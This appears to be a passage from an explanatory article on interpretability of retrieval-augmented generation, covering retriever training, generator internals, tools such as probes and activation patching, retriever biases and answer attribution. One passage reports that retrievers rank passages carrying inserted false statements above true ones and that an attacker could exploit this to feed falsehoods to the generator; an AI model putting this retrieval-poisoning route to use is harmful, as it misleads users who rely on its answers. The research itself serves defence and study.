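# Interpretability of retrieval-augmented generation: how retriever and generator divide the work

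## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how researchers look inside it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers queries using text that a search step has just fetched. One model, the retriever, scores the passages in a stored collection against the query and returns the highest-scoring ones. A second model, the generator, writes the answer from the query and those passages. The generator also stores facts it learned in training in its weights, which researchers call its parametric knowledge, or memory. An answer can therefore come from the passages, memory or both, and its wording rarely reveals which. Interpretability researchers try to find out, partly by varying the passages and partly by examining the numbers inside the two models.

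### From query to answer

Most of the retriever's work happens before a query arrives. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which named the method, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They used an encoder network to turn each passage into a vector and stored the vectors in a searchable index. When a query such as "What is the capital of Poland?" arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system compares that vector with the stored ones and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.

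The system then pastes the passages next to the query. The generator splits this input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary is the first token of the answer. It picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the computation for the next token until the answer is complete.

In the 2020 design the retriever's scores stay in play throughout. Write x for the query, z for a passage and y for an answer of N tokens. The retriever gives each passage a probability from the inner product of the two vectors:

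$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

The generator reads the query together with one passage at a time, so k passages mean k separate runs. The version that Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole answer under each passage and adds up the results, weighted by the retriever's probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

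Suppose the retriever returns two passages. One has weight 0.6 and wrongly lists London as the capital; the other has weight 0.4 and lists Warsaw. The generator's probability of answering "London" is 0.8 with the London passage and 0.05 with the Warsaw passage. The total probability of "London" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, and the London passage supplies 0.48 of it, or 96%. The formula therefore provides an attribution, a score for how much each passage contributed to the output, without any extra tool.

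RAG-Token, the other version, takes the weighted sum afresh at every token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The difference between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token matters when an answer needs facts from two passages. For example, an answer might have to name two books when each of two equally weighted passages names only one. If each title is one token, with probability 0.9 under the passage that contains it and 0.1 under the other, RAG-Sequence gives the pair a probability of 0.09, because neither passage supports both titles. RAG-Token gives the pair a probability of 0.25.

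Lewis and colleagues gave RAG-Token the input "Hemingway" and had it write a quiz clue. When the model produced the word "Sun", the passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* received most of the credit, and a different passage did at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the credit spread out again. The researchers suspected that the generator had memorized the rest of the titles, so they gave the opening words to the same kind of generator without retrieval, and it completed them. This single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that retrieved text can start a phrase that the generator finishes from memory, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the passage.

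Keeping the weights in the formula also lets the generator's errors train the retriever. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), which uses the same architecture, describes how the query encoder learns to give more weight to passages that help produce the correct tokens.

Most current systems drop all of this. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, define RAG in the form now common:

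$$\hat{y}\sim p_\theta(Y\mid I,q,S_q)$$

Here I is an instruction, q the query and S_q the set of retrieved passages. The retriever's probability does not appear, because the system discards the scores after using them to select the passages. A passage that scored far above the rest is therefore treated the same in the prompt as one that scored just high enough to be included. The retriever influences the generator only through which passages it selects and the order in which they appear.

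The generator also reads all the passages in one run, so it can combine them, compare them or ignore them. Unlike in the 2020 design, no weighted sum shows how much each passage contributed to the answer, so researchers have to work that out by experiment.

### Retrieved, influential, right

A good case for such experiments comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Their prompt states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks what the capital of Poland is. The model learned "Warsaw" in training, so the two possible answers have different origins and a reader can tell them apart at a glance. (No retriever takes part. A single false sentence stands in for a retrieved passage, which makes the test clean and also rather unlike a real prompt with several hundred words of mixed relevance.)

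This example separates three questions that discussions of RAG often conflate: whether the system retrieved the evidence, whether the evidence influenced the answer, and whether the answer is right. If the passage says London and the generator answers "London" because of it, the system retrieved the evidence and used it, but the answer is wrong. If the passage says Warsaw and the generator answers "Warsaw", the answer is right, but the passage may not have influenced it. If the generator answers "Warsaw" despite the London passage, the answer is right even though the retrieved text contradicts it.

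Real systems show the same gaps. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on FEVER, in which a model checks claims against Wikipedia. For 90% of claims, the top ten retrieved articles included one that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the system labelled 72.5% of claims correctly in the three-way version of the task. The generator may not account for all of that gap, since the system can retrieve the right article without the right passage from it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Yeh and Li tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on trivia questions it could not answer unaided. Given a relevant passage, the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still answered 35.6% of them wrongly.

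Researchers can check retrieval and correctness fairly easily by comparing the passages, or the answer, with a reference. To test whether the passages influenced the answer, they need to intervene. Lewis and colleagues did this by swapping the whole index. They asked who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the index from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. The generator's weights were the same in every run, so the retrieved text must have caused the difference.

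A finer measure compares the generator's full list of next-token probabilities with and without the passage. The usual yardstick is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no word in common. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Warsaw" and "London". The generator gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the passage, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The average is 0.5 for each word. Both halves of the formula equal 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) = 0.53, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the passage had moved the probabilities only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.014 bits. The answer would still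 be "Warsaw" even though the passage had doubled the probability of "London", so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that a passage had no influence.

The divergence measures how far apart P and Q are, and whether that difference shows correlation or cause depends on where P and Q come from. Here they come from two runs that differ only in the passage, so the difference is an effect of the passage. The divergence does not measure which word gained probability or what happened inside the generator. More generally, Yeh and Li note that output alone cannot show whether the generator used the evidence, had its memory suppressed by the passage, or switched to declining to answer.

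### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current generators are transformers, and most of the research concerns the decoder-only kind, which treats prompt and answer as one sequence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each token starts as a vector. A stack of layers then updates that vector by addition:

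$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}=\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1,i}+\text{Attn}_{\ell,i}+\text{FF}_{\ell,i}$$

The running vector at position i is the residual stream, and its value after layer ℓ is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model chooses the first word of the answer using only the probabilities at the final position of the prompt.

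The term Attn comes from the layer's several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position, takes the weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the current position. The term FF comes from the feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

In RAG, the word "London" is in the passage and the answer begins at the end of the prompt, so only attention heads can carry the word there. Feed-forward layers are often thought to store the model's facts. Some RAG methods therefore assume that attention supplies information from the passage and feed-forward layers supply information from memory.

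The division between attention heads that read the passage and feed-forward layers that recall facts from memory holds only roughly. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J as the models completed factual sentences from memory, without a passage, and found that attention heads typically extracted the fact in the final step. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one head whose weights map countries to their capitals. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than feed-forward layers do, at least at the last token of the subject's name. An active attention head therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the generator is using the passage.

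### Tools that read hidden states

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state **h**. A linear probe computes g(W**h** + b), with W and b learned from labelled examples. For the Poland prompt, a researcher could collect hidden states for many countries, half with a true sentence before the question and half with a false one, and train a probe to distinguish them. If the probe succeeds on countries left out of its training data, the hidden states contain information about the conflict.

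That is only a correlation. The information may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a leftover from earlier processing, which nothing downstream uses. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. A probe that does well on these is memorising words rather than detecting a property of the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these objections and others about baselines and the choice of classifier. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues tested for a causal role by deleting the direction a probe had found and measuring how much the model's performance suffered.

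The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from the middle of the stack, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}[\mathbf{h}_\ell]\,W_U$$

W_U is the output matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. If we apply the lens to each layer at the last position of the Poland prompt, "Warsaw" might rank first halfway through the layers and "London" near the end. That would look very much like the passage overriding the model's memorized answer.

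Such a reading would also be only a correlation, and the logit lens has known faults. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favours some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token. Finding "London" at the position where the passage says "London" may therefore only reflect the input. Their replacement, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They then deleted the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens and found that these tended to matter disproportionately to the model too. This supports using the tuned lens in general, but any particular reading could still be wrong.

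A recurring refinement of the lens in work on RAG applies the output matrix to what a single attention head adds, then subtracts the score for "Warsaw" from the score for "London". Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads of the model Pythia-1.4b to find candidate heads that favour one answer or the other. Because these scores show only a correlation, they then strengthened or weakened the chosen heads to test whether the model's answers changed.

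The other refinement computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the lens's distributions just before and just after a feed-forward layer. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses this divergence to score how much parametric knowledge the layer adds. The divergence measures only how much the readout changed, and attributing that change to parametric knowledge assumes that feed-forward layers hold the facts. Sun and colleagues call their metrics proxies.

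Sparse autoencoders try to find out what a hidden state contains without a researcher naming the property in advance. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites **h** as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds **h** from the list:

$$\mathbf{f}=\text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity in **f**. Ideally, each feature that stays active stands for something a person can recognise, such as British cities or sentences that define a capital. If such a feature activates on the London passage, that is again only a correlation. Switching it off and checking whether the answer changes would be a causal test. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites work by Ferrando and colleagues that found directions for knowledge about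 entities in base models this way, and showed that they affect how chat models behave. The features are less impressive as readouts, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes evaluations in which they did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

### Tools that intervene

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To apply it to the Poland prompt, a researcher first runs the prompt with the London passage and saves the activations. The researcher then runs an otherwise identical prompt whose passage says Oslo, but overwrites a single activation, such as the residual stream at the city's position after layer 10, with its value from the London run. If the answer moves from "Oslo" towards "London", that activation carried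 the name of the city. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest.

The result is causal evidence, but only about the difference between the two prompts. Both passages contradict the generator's memory, so comparing them cannot reveal which components respond to the contradiction. To find those components, the second passage would have to say Warsaw, the answer in the generator's memory.

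The direction of copying also matters. Copying a value from the run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the value is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and the reverse copy tests whether it is *necessary*. If two heads each carry "London" to the end of the prompt and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the answer needs both heads, restoring only one in the Oslo run changes nothing, although each is essential. Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis shows that an unchanged output doesn't always mean the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, says it does.

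When researchers disable an important head, a backup head sometimes takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. Because of such complications, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends accepting a mechanism only if patching restores the behaviour, deletion destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples that weren't used to find it.

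Attention knockout tests a route instead of a location. To stop position r from reading position c, Geva and colleagues set the corresponding entry of the attention mask M to minus infinity in every head j of a layer:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j}=-\infty\quad\text{for all } j$$

The softmax turns this into an attention weight of exactly zero. The researchers blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and tested each model on about 1,200 factual queries it had answered correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

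For the Poland prompt, the same operation would stop the last position from reading "London" in the passage. If the probability of "London" then drops sharply, the generator needed that direct route in those layers, which is a causal finding. If the probability doesn't change, the conclusion is weaker, because an earlier layer may already have copied "London" to one of the words in the question, and the last position can still read it there.

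## What makes a retriever choose a passage

Researchers can use the same tools on dense retrievers, which compare vectors, because these are usually transformers too. A retriever outputs only one score per passage, which is much simpler than a generator's output. To explain why it chose a passage, researchers need to find what raised that score, and the retriever's training is the natural place to start.

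### Training by contrast

Lewis and colleagues took their retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), a method known as DPR. Its two encoders are copies of BERT, an older language model, and as Chang (2025), in *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages*, explains, neither sees the other's input. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

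$$s(q,p)=\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{p}=\sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the query "What is the capital of Poland?" has the vector (2, 1, 0), and the collection holds three passages.

| Passage about | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw as Poland's capital | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 4 | 0.715 |
| Poland's population | (1.5, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.263 |
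| Photosynthesis | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.022 |

The last column applies the softmax to the scores. Training uses these probabilities. Each training query comes with a matching passage p⁺ and several non-matching passages p⁻, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders to reduce a loss that *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) gives in its standard form:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_{p^-}e^{s(q,p^-)}}$$

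In the example, the loss is −ln 0.715, or about 0.34. It shrinks when the Warsaw passage's score rises or the other scores fall. The gradient of the loss with respect to each non-matching score equals that passage's current probability, so a training step pushes the population passage's score down about twelve times as hard as the photosynthesis passage's.

What the retriever learns depends heavily on which non-matching passages are used in training. DPR gets most of them by reusing the passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch. Nearly all of these are off topic, so the retriever can pick out the right passage by a name or subject it shares with the question. To force finer distinctions, developers add "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but aren't the match. They find these with BM25, a formula that scores word overlap, or with an earlier version of the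 retriever.

With only 1,000 of these training examples, DPR outperformed BM25 on Natural Questions, although its accuracy kept improving up to 59,000. This suggests that pretrained BERT already had most of what retrieval requires.

### What training changes inside the encoder

Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, compared BERT before and after DPR training. They trained linear probes on each layer's hidden states to pick, from two to five passages, the one that answered a query. The wrong passages were hard negatives, which usually differ from the right one by one or two facts. With two passages, the best probe on ordinary BERT was right 84% of the time, and the best probe on the trained retriever was right 83% of the time. With five passages, the figures were 61% and 60%. At the last layer alone, the trained retriever was behind, at 56%.

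DPR training did not improve BERT's ability to tell these passages apart, yet ordinary BERT is a very poor search engine. Reichman and Heck used both versions to search 21 million Wikipedia passages for "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings". Ordinary BERT's top five included passages from the articles "Eye of Ra" and "The Enchanted Apples of Oz". The trained retriever's top five came from articles on Saruman (twice), Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas. A likely explanation is that a probe can learn which parts of the hidden states to compare, whereas the dot product is fixed. Contrastive training rearranges the vectors until the dot product can identify relevant passages.

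The rearrangement is visible in individual neurons. Reichman and Heck scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by gradually raising its weight from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the output. They then counted the neurons that scored more than a tenth of the highest score. For the *Lord of the Rings* query, the count rose from 100 before training to 533 after it. They conclude that training creates more routes to the same stored knowledge. But because the threshold depends on the highest score, the count shows only that influence is spread over more neurons.

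Their boldest claim is that a retriever can only retrieve over knowledge already in its base model. To test this, they used three model-editing methods to overwrite facts in BERT, then trained the edited model with DPR. Depending on the method, 81% to 100% of the removed facts were still missing after training. This is decent evidence that DPR training adds little knowledge, but they counted a fact as missing when the probe failed to pick the right passage. An edit that damaged everything BERT had learned about a subject would produce the same result as one that removed a single fact, and the researchers acknowledge that the edits probably removed related associations too.

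### Reading the finished vector

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to list what a retriever's vectors contain. Park, Kim and Ko encoded 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries with SimLM, a dense retriever, and trained autoencoders to rebuild the vectors. They gave each autoencoder 32 times as many features as a vector has entries and limited it to an average of 32, 48, 64 or 128 active features per text. A language model described each feature after reading the passages that activated it most. For a passage on prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", and weaker ones covered inflation and salary trends.

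A decomposition like this is worth interpreting only if it preserves the information the retriever uses. Park and colleagues tested this by searching with the rebuilt vectors. They measured MRR@10, which scores each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and averages the scores. The original vectors scored 0.411, compared with 0.328 for vectors rebuilt from 32 active features and 0.371 for vectors rebuilt from 128. But the features were harder to interpret when more were active. GPT-4.1 mini was shown nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to identify the one that didn't. Its accuracy fell from 86% with 32 active features to 76% with 128.

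The feature descriptions also let people predict the retriever's behaviour. Given only the descriptions and feature strengths, annotators identified the original passage among ten candidates 94% of the time. This was probably fairly easy, since the other nine were random. In a better test, annotators saw the features of a query and two passages and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases.

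Park and colleagues then built a search engine that scores passages only by the features they share with the query, with weights adapted from BM25. Its best version reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, about 90% of SimLM's score and twice BM25's 0.183. Overlap in recognisable topics can therefore reproduce most of SimLM's ranking quality. This doesn't prove that SimLM computes its scores this way, and the version with the most readable features loses a fifth of SimLM's ranking quality.

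Later work has kept the approach and adjusted the autoencoder. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drops the usual penalty on feature activity because the penalty also shrinks features that should stay strong. Instead, its autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each text and sets the rest to zero.

### Counting words

A list of features describes the finished vector but not how the encoder produced it. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) gave the first causal account of that process in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied whether TAS-B, a small BERT-style retriever with six layers of twelve attention heads, follows an old rule of search engines. The rule is that if two passages are equally long, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher.

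To isolate the effect of one extra word, they took real search queries from the MS MARCO dataset and edited the passages that TAS-B might return. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they appended "snowfall" to one copy of a passage and the filler word "a" to another. They then copied activations from the run with "snowfall" into the run with the filler and measured how much of the score difference came back:

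$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{query word}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the filler passage scores 100, the "snowfall" passage 104 and the patched run 103, the impact is 0.75.

In the early layers, the extra score came from the positions of the added word and of any earlier occurrence of it. By the last two layers, it came from a marker token at the start of the passage, from which TAS-B takes the passage's vector. Patching in four attention heads recovered the whole score difference, and disabling them reduced performance. Two of the heads, in the first two layers, mostly attended from the added word to its other occurrences, as a head that counts repetitions would. The other two, in the third and fourth layers, spread their attention differently and seemed to combine the count with other signs of relevance.

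The four heads mattered only for passages that already ranked near the top, and had almost no effect on those in the lowest-ranked tenth. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the heads amplify relevance rather than detect it. When the researchers removed a query word from a passage instead of adding one, they found no important heads.

In 2025 two groups at the University of Amsterdam, with one researcher in common, repeated the experiment. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads when they appended the word. When they put the word at the beginning of the passage, the effects shrank towards zero, and three of the four heads now had the lowest impact of all. In Spanish and Chinese no head stood out, although the signal still started at the query word and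 ended at the marker token. (The model's training was in English, which may explain this.)

Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, revised the setup and found only three of the four heads. These heads raised the score when the word came at the end and lowered it when the word came at the beginning. They also found that repeating a word had diminishing returns. After about ten added copies, another copy raised the score by less than 0.5%. Ranking functions such as BM25 have the same property by design.

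Both reproductions support the finding that TAS-B tracks repeated query words and that the count ends up in the passage's vector. The evidence for a fixed set of counting heads is weaker, because the results depend on where the word is added and on the language. All three studies used queries for which adding a word changed the scores a lot. This selection makes the effect easy to trace but gives little evidence of how much word counting matters in ordinary searches.

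### Short, early and literal

Chen and colleagues noticed in a handful of queries that an added word raised the score less the later it appeared. They suspected the training data was the cause, because MS MARCO puts each page's title at the start of the text. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested six dense retrievers for this and several other biases. They used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with labelled facts, which let them move or remove the one sentence that answers a query. Each test used 250 queries, each paired with two versions of a passage that differed in a single respect.

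Every retriever gave a lower score when the answer sentence came later in the passage. They all also scored the answer sentence higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it. Repeating the name of the person or thing in the query also raised the score, but less reliably.

Exact wording strongly affected the scores. When a query used the short form of a name, a passage with the same short form outscored one with the long form. For Dragon+, one of the best retrievers tested, the t-statistic (the average score difference divided by its standard error) was 16.6, where anything above 1.97 is significant. Over 250 pairs, that corresponds to an average gap of about one standard deviation. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, likewise found that neural retrievers rely on keywords shared with the query.

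The presence of an answer influenced scores surprisingly little compared with these effects. When the researchers replaced the answer sentence with another sentence about the same subject, most retrievers correctly gave the passage a lower score, but Contriever, which was trained on raw text without labelled queries, gave it a higher one.

To see where the scores came from, Fayyaz and colleagues used a method called DecompX, which splits each vector into parts that trace back to single tokens. Because the dot product distributes over sums, the score splits as well:

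$$s(q,p)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{q}_i^\top\mathbf{p}_j$$

Here **q**ᵢ is the part of the query's vector that comes from its token i, and **p**ⱼ is the part of the passage's vector that comes from its token j. Matching names contributed more to the score than the words of the answer did. In one failure, the match between "esteban gomez" in the query and "estevao gomes" in the passage added little to the score.

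These biases are not equally common in practice. The researchers examined 60 real retrieval errors, allowing more than one cause per error, and attributed 33 to long passages and 11 to literal matching. They attributed only 2 to position bias, although it was very clear in the controlled test.

The length problem follows from representing a whole passage with one vector. Two of the six retrievers, both versions of Contriever, average the vectors of all the tokens, so a passage's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose a sentence with the answer would score 4 by itself, and eight unrelated sentences of the same length would score 0.5 each. If the surrounding text didn't change the token vectors, the full passage would score (4 + 8 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.9. A single sentence that mentions the right subject without answering the question could easily score higher. The other four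 retrievers use the marker token's vector instead of an average, but they also have to fit the answer and everything around it into a vector of fixed length.

### Similarity and usefulness

Fayyaz and colleagues combined the biases in a final test, and one pair of passages from it shows that retrievers can score a passage higher than one that is more useful to a generator. The query is "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" One passage repeats the game's title twice and says that the game received mixed reviews. The other says that Ubisoft published the game, but in the middle of a text about Isa, a town in Nigeria. The retrievers scored the first passage higher, although only the second can help a generator that doesn't know the publisher.

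Across 250 pairs of passages, the six retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The test is deliberately unfair, because few real passages surround the answer with unrelated text, such as a fact about a video game inside eight sentences about a Nigerian town. By comparison, Dragon+ had a top-ten recall of 74% on Natural Questions. The pairs show what the retrievers' scores leave out, but they don't estimate how often retrieval fails.

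When the generators were given passages with the answer among unrelated sentences, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 88%. With the repetitive passages, the models were slightly less accurate than with no passage, partly because they sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

The difference arises because a dense retriever encodes the passage before it receives the query, so the vector has to serve every question someone might ask about the passage. The generator processes the question and the passage together, so its attention heads can pick out the sentence relevant to the question.

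There is also a deeper difference. Similarity depends only on the query and the passage, while usefulness also depends on the generator. For a correct answer y*, one simple way to measure it is the gain in log-probability that the passage brings:

$$u(p)=\log P(y^*\mid q,p)-\log P(y^*\mid q)$$

If a generator already gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, a passage that raises it to 0.95 has a usefulness of 0.05. If the generator gives "Ubisoft" a probability of 0.1 and a passage raises it to 0.9, the usefulness is 2.2. The two passages could have identical retrieval scores. A passage's usefulness also depends on the other passages in the prompt, because a second copy of the same fact adds little.

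Passages that a retriever prefers can also make the generator's answers worse. Fayyaz and colleagues added a false statement to the repetitive passages, for example that Electronic Arts published the game. Five of the six retrievers ranked these passages above the ones with the true answer every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. The researchers report that generators given the false passages did 34% worse than generators given no passages. An attacker who knows what raises a retriever's score can use this to get false passages to the generator.

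### Larger retrievers

Most of this evidence comes from encoders of BERT's generation. Retrievers built on large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, now lead the main retrieval benchmarks and may not share these weaknesses.

The little evidence available suggests that larger retrievers have not solved this problem. Fayyaz and colleagues ran their combined test on ReasonIR-8B, a retriever with eight billion parameters, and it scored the passage with the answer higher in only 8% of cases. That is better than the small encoders but still very poor. The much smaller ColBERT reached 7.6% by keeping a separate vector for every token, so keeping more of the passage helped about as much as using a far larger model. Fayyaz and colleagues also cite a study of position bias by Coelho and colleagues that includes RepLLaMA, a retriever built on the Llama language model. In that study, the bias appeared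 during contrastive pre-training and grew worse with fine-tuning on MS MARCO. If training is the cause, there is no obvious reason why size alone would remove the bias.

Larger embedding models evidently still rely on literal matching. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact Or Facsimile?*, compared 12 embedding models with the language models they came from on a benchmark of factual questions. Every embedding model was less accurate than its original, by 12 to 43 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 reworded the correct options without changing their meaning, more than two thirds of the embedding models' correct choices became wrong.

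This result may be compatible with Reichman and Heck's finding that contrastive training left BERT's knowledge largely unchanged, because the two studies used different measures. Reichman and Heck trained probes on the hidden states, while Wu and colleagues judged the embedding models by the similarity of their final vectors. The layers of a large retriever may still contain the knowledge even if it has no effect on the retriever's scores. Probing the same 12 models layer by layer would show whether they do.

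The findings about individual heads are the least likely to carry over to other retrievers. They come from one six-layer encoder and were weaker when the added word was at the front of the passage. Many large language models let each token attend only to earlier ones, so a marker at the start of the passage could not collect information from the rest. A retriever built on such a model would have to build its vector elsewhere, and any heads that count words would have to send their results there.

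## Tracing an answer back to the passages that produced it

The retriever's scores explain why a passage reached the prompt, but not whether the answer depends on it. The most direct test is to remove the passage and run the generator again, but the second run may word the same answer differently. If "Ubisoft published the game" becomes "The publisher was Ubisoft", the text has changed, but removing the passage may not have affected the fact.

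Researchers get around this by holding the answer fixed. The generator first writes an answer R from the full set of passages D. The researchers then place the same answer after a prompt with some passages missing and record the probability that the generator gives to each token of it. If S is the set of passages still in the prompt, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(R\mid S,q)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(r_j\mid S,q,r_{1:j-1})$$

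Only S differs between runs, so the missing text causes any change in the probability. Each test takes one pass through the generator, which can score all the tokens at once because they already exist.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution. It also uses a distinction from earlier work between contributive attribution, which looks for text that caused the answer, and corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. A passage can cause an answer without supporting it, and vice versa.

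### When two passages carry the same fact

Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time. The score of passage i is the resulting fall in log-probability:

$$\text{LOO}_i=\log P(R\mid D,q)-\log P(R\mid D\setminus\{i\},q)$$

A prompt with k passages needs k + 1 runs, one with everything and one without each passage.

Suppose someone asks who published Assassin's Creed Unity, and the generator gives "Ubisoft" a probability of 0.10 without any passages. Passages A and B both name Ubisoft, and either alone raises the probability to 0.90. Now suppose the question asks for the publisher of the game whose hero is Arno Dorian. Passage A names the game and passage B names its publisher, so the generator needs both.

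| Passages in the prompt | A and B state the same fact | The generator needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When A and B state the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer's probability at 0.90, so both passages score zero even though together they raised it by 0.80. When the answer depends on both passages, each scores 0.80, and the scores add up to twice their combined effect.

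Duplicates are common in RAG because the retriever selects every passage for its similarity to the same query. Randl and colleagues note that retrieved passages often overlap in content.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with duplicates by testing each passage in every possible combination. If v(S) is the probability of the answer with the passages in S, the value of passage i is

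$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Start with an empty prompt, add the passages in random order, and credit each one with the change it causes when it arrives. The Shapley value is a passage's average credit over all possible orders. With two duplicates, A earns 0.80 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

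$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.90-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.90)=0.40$$

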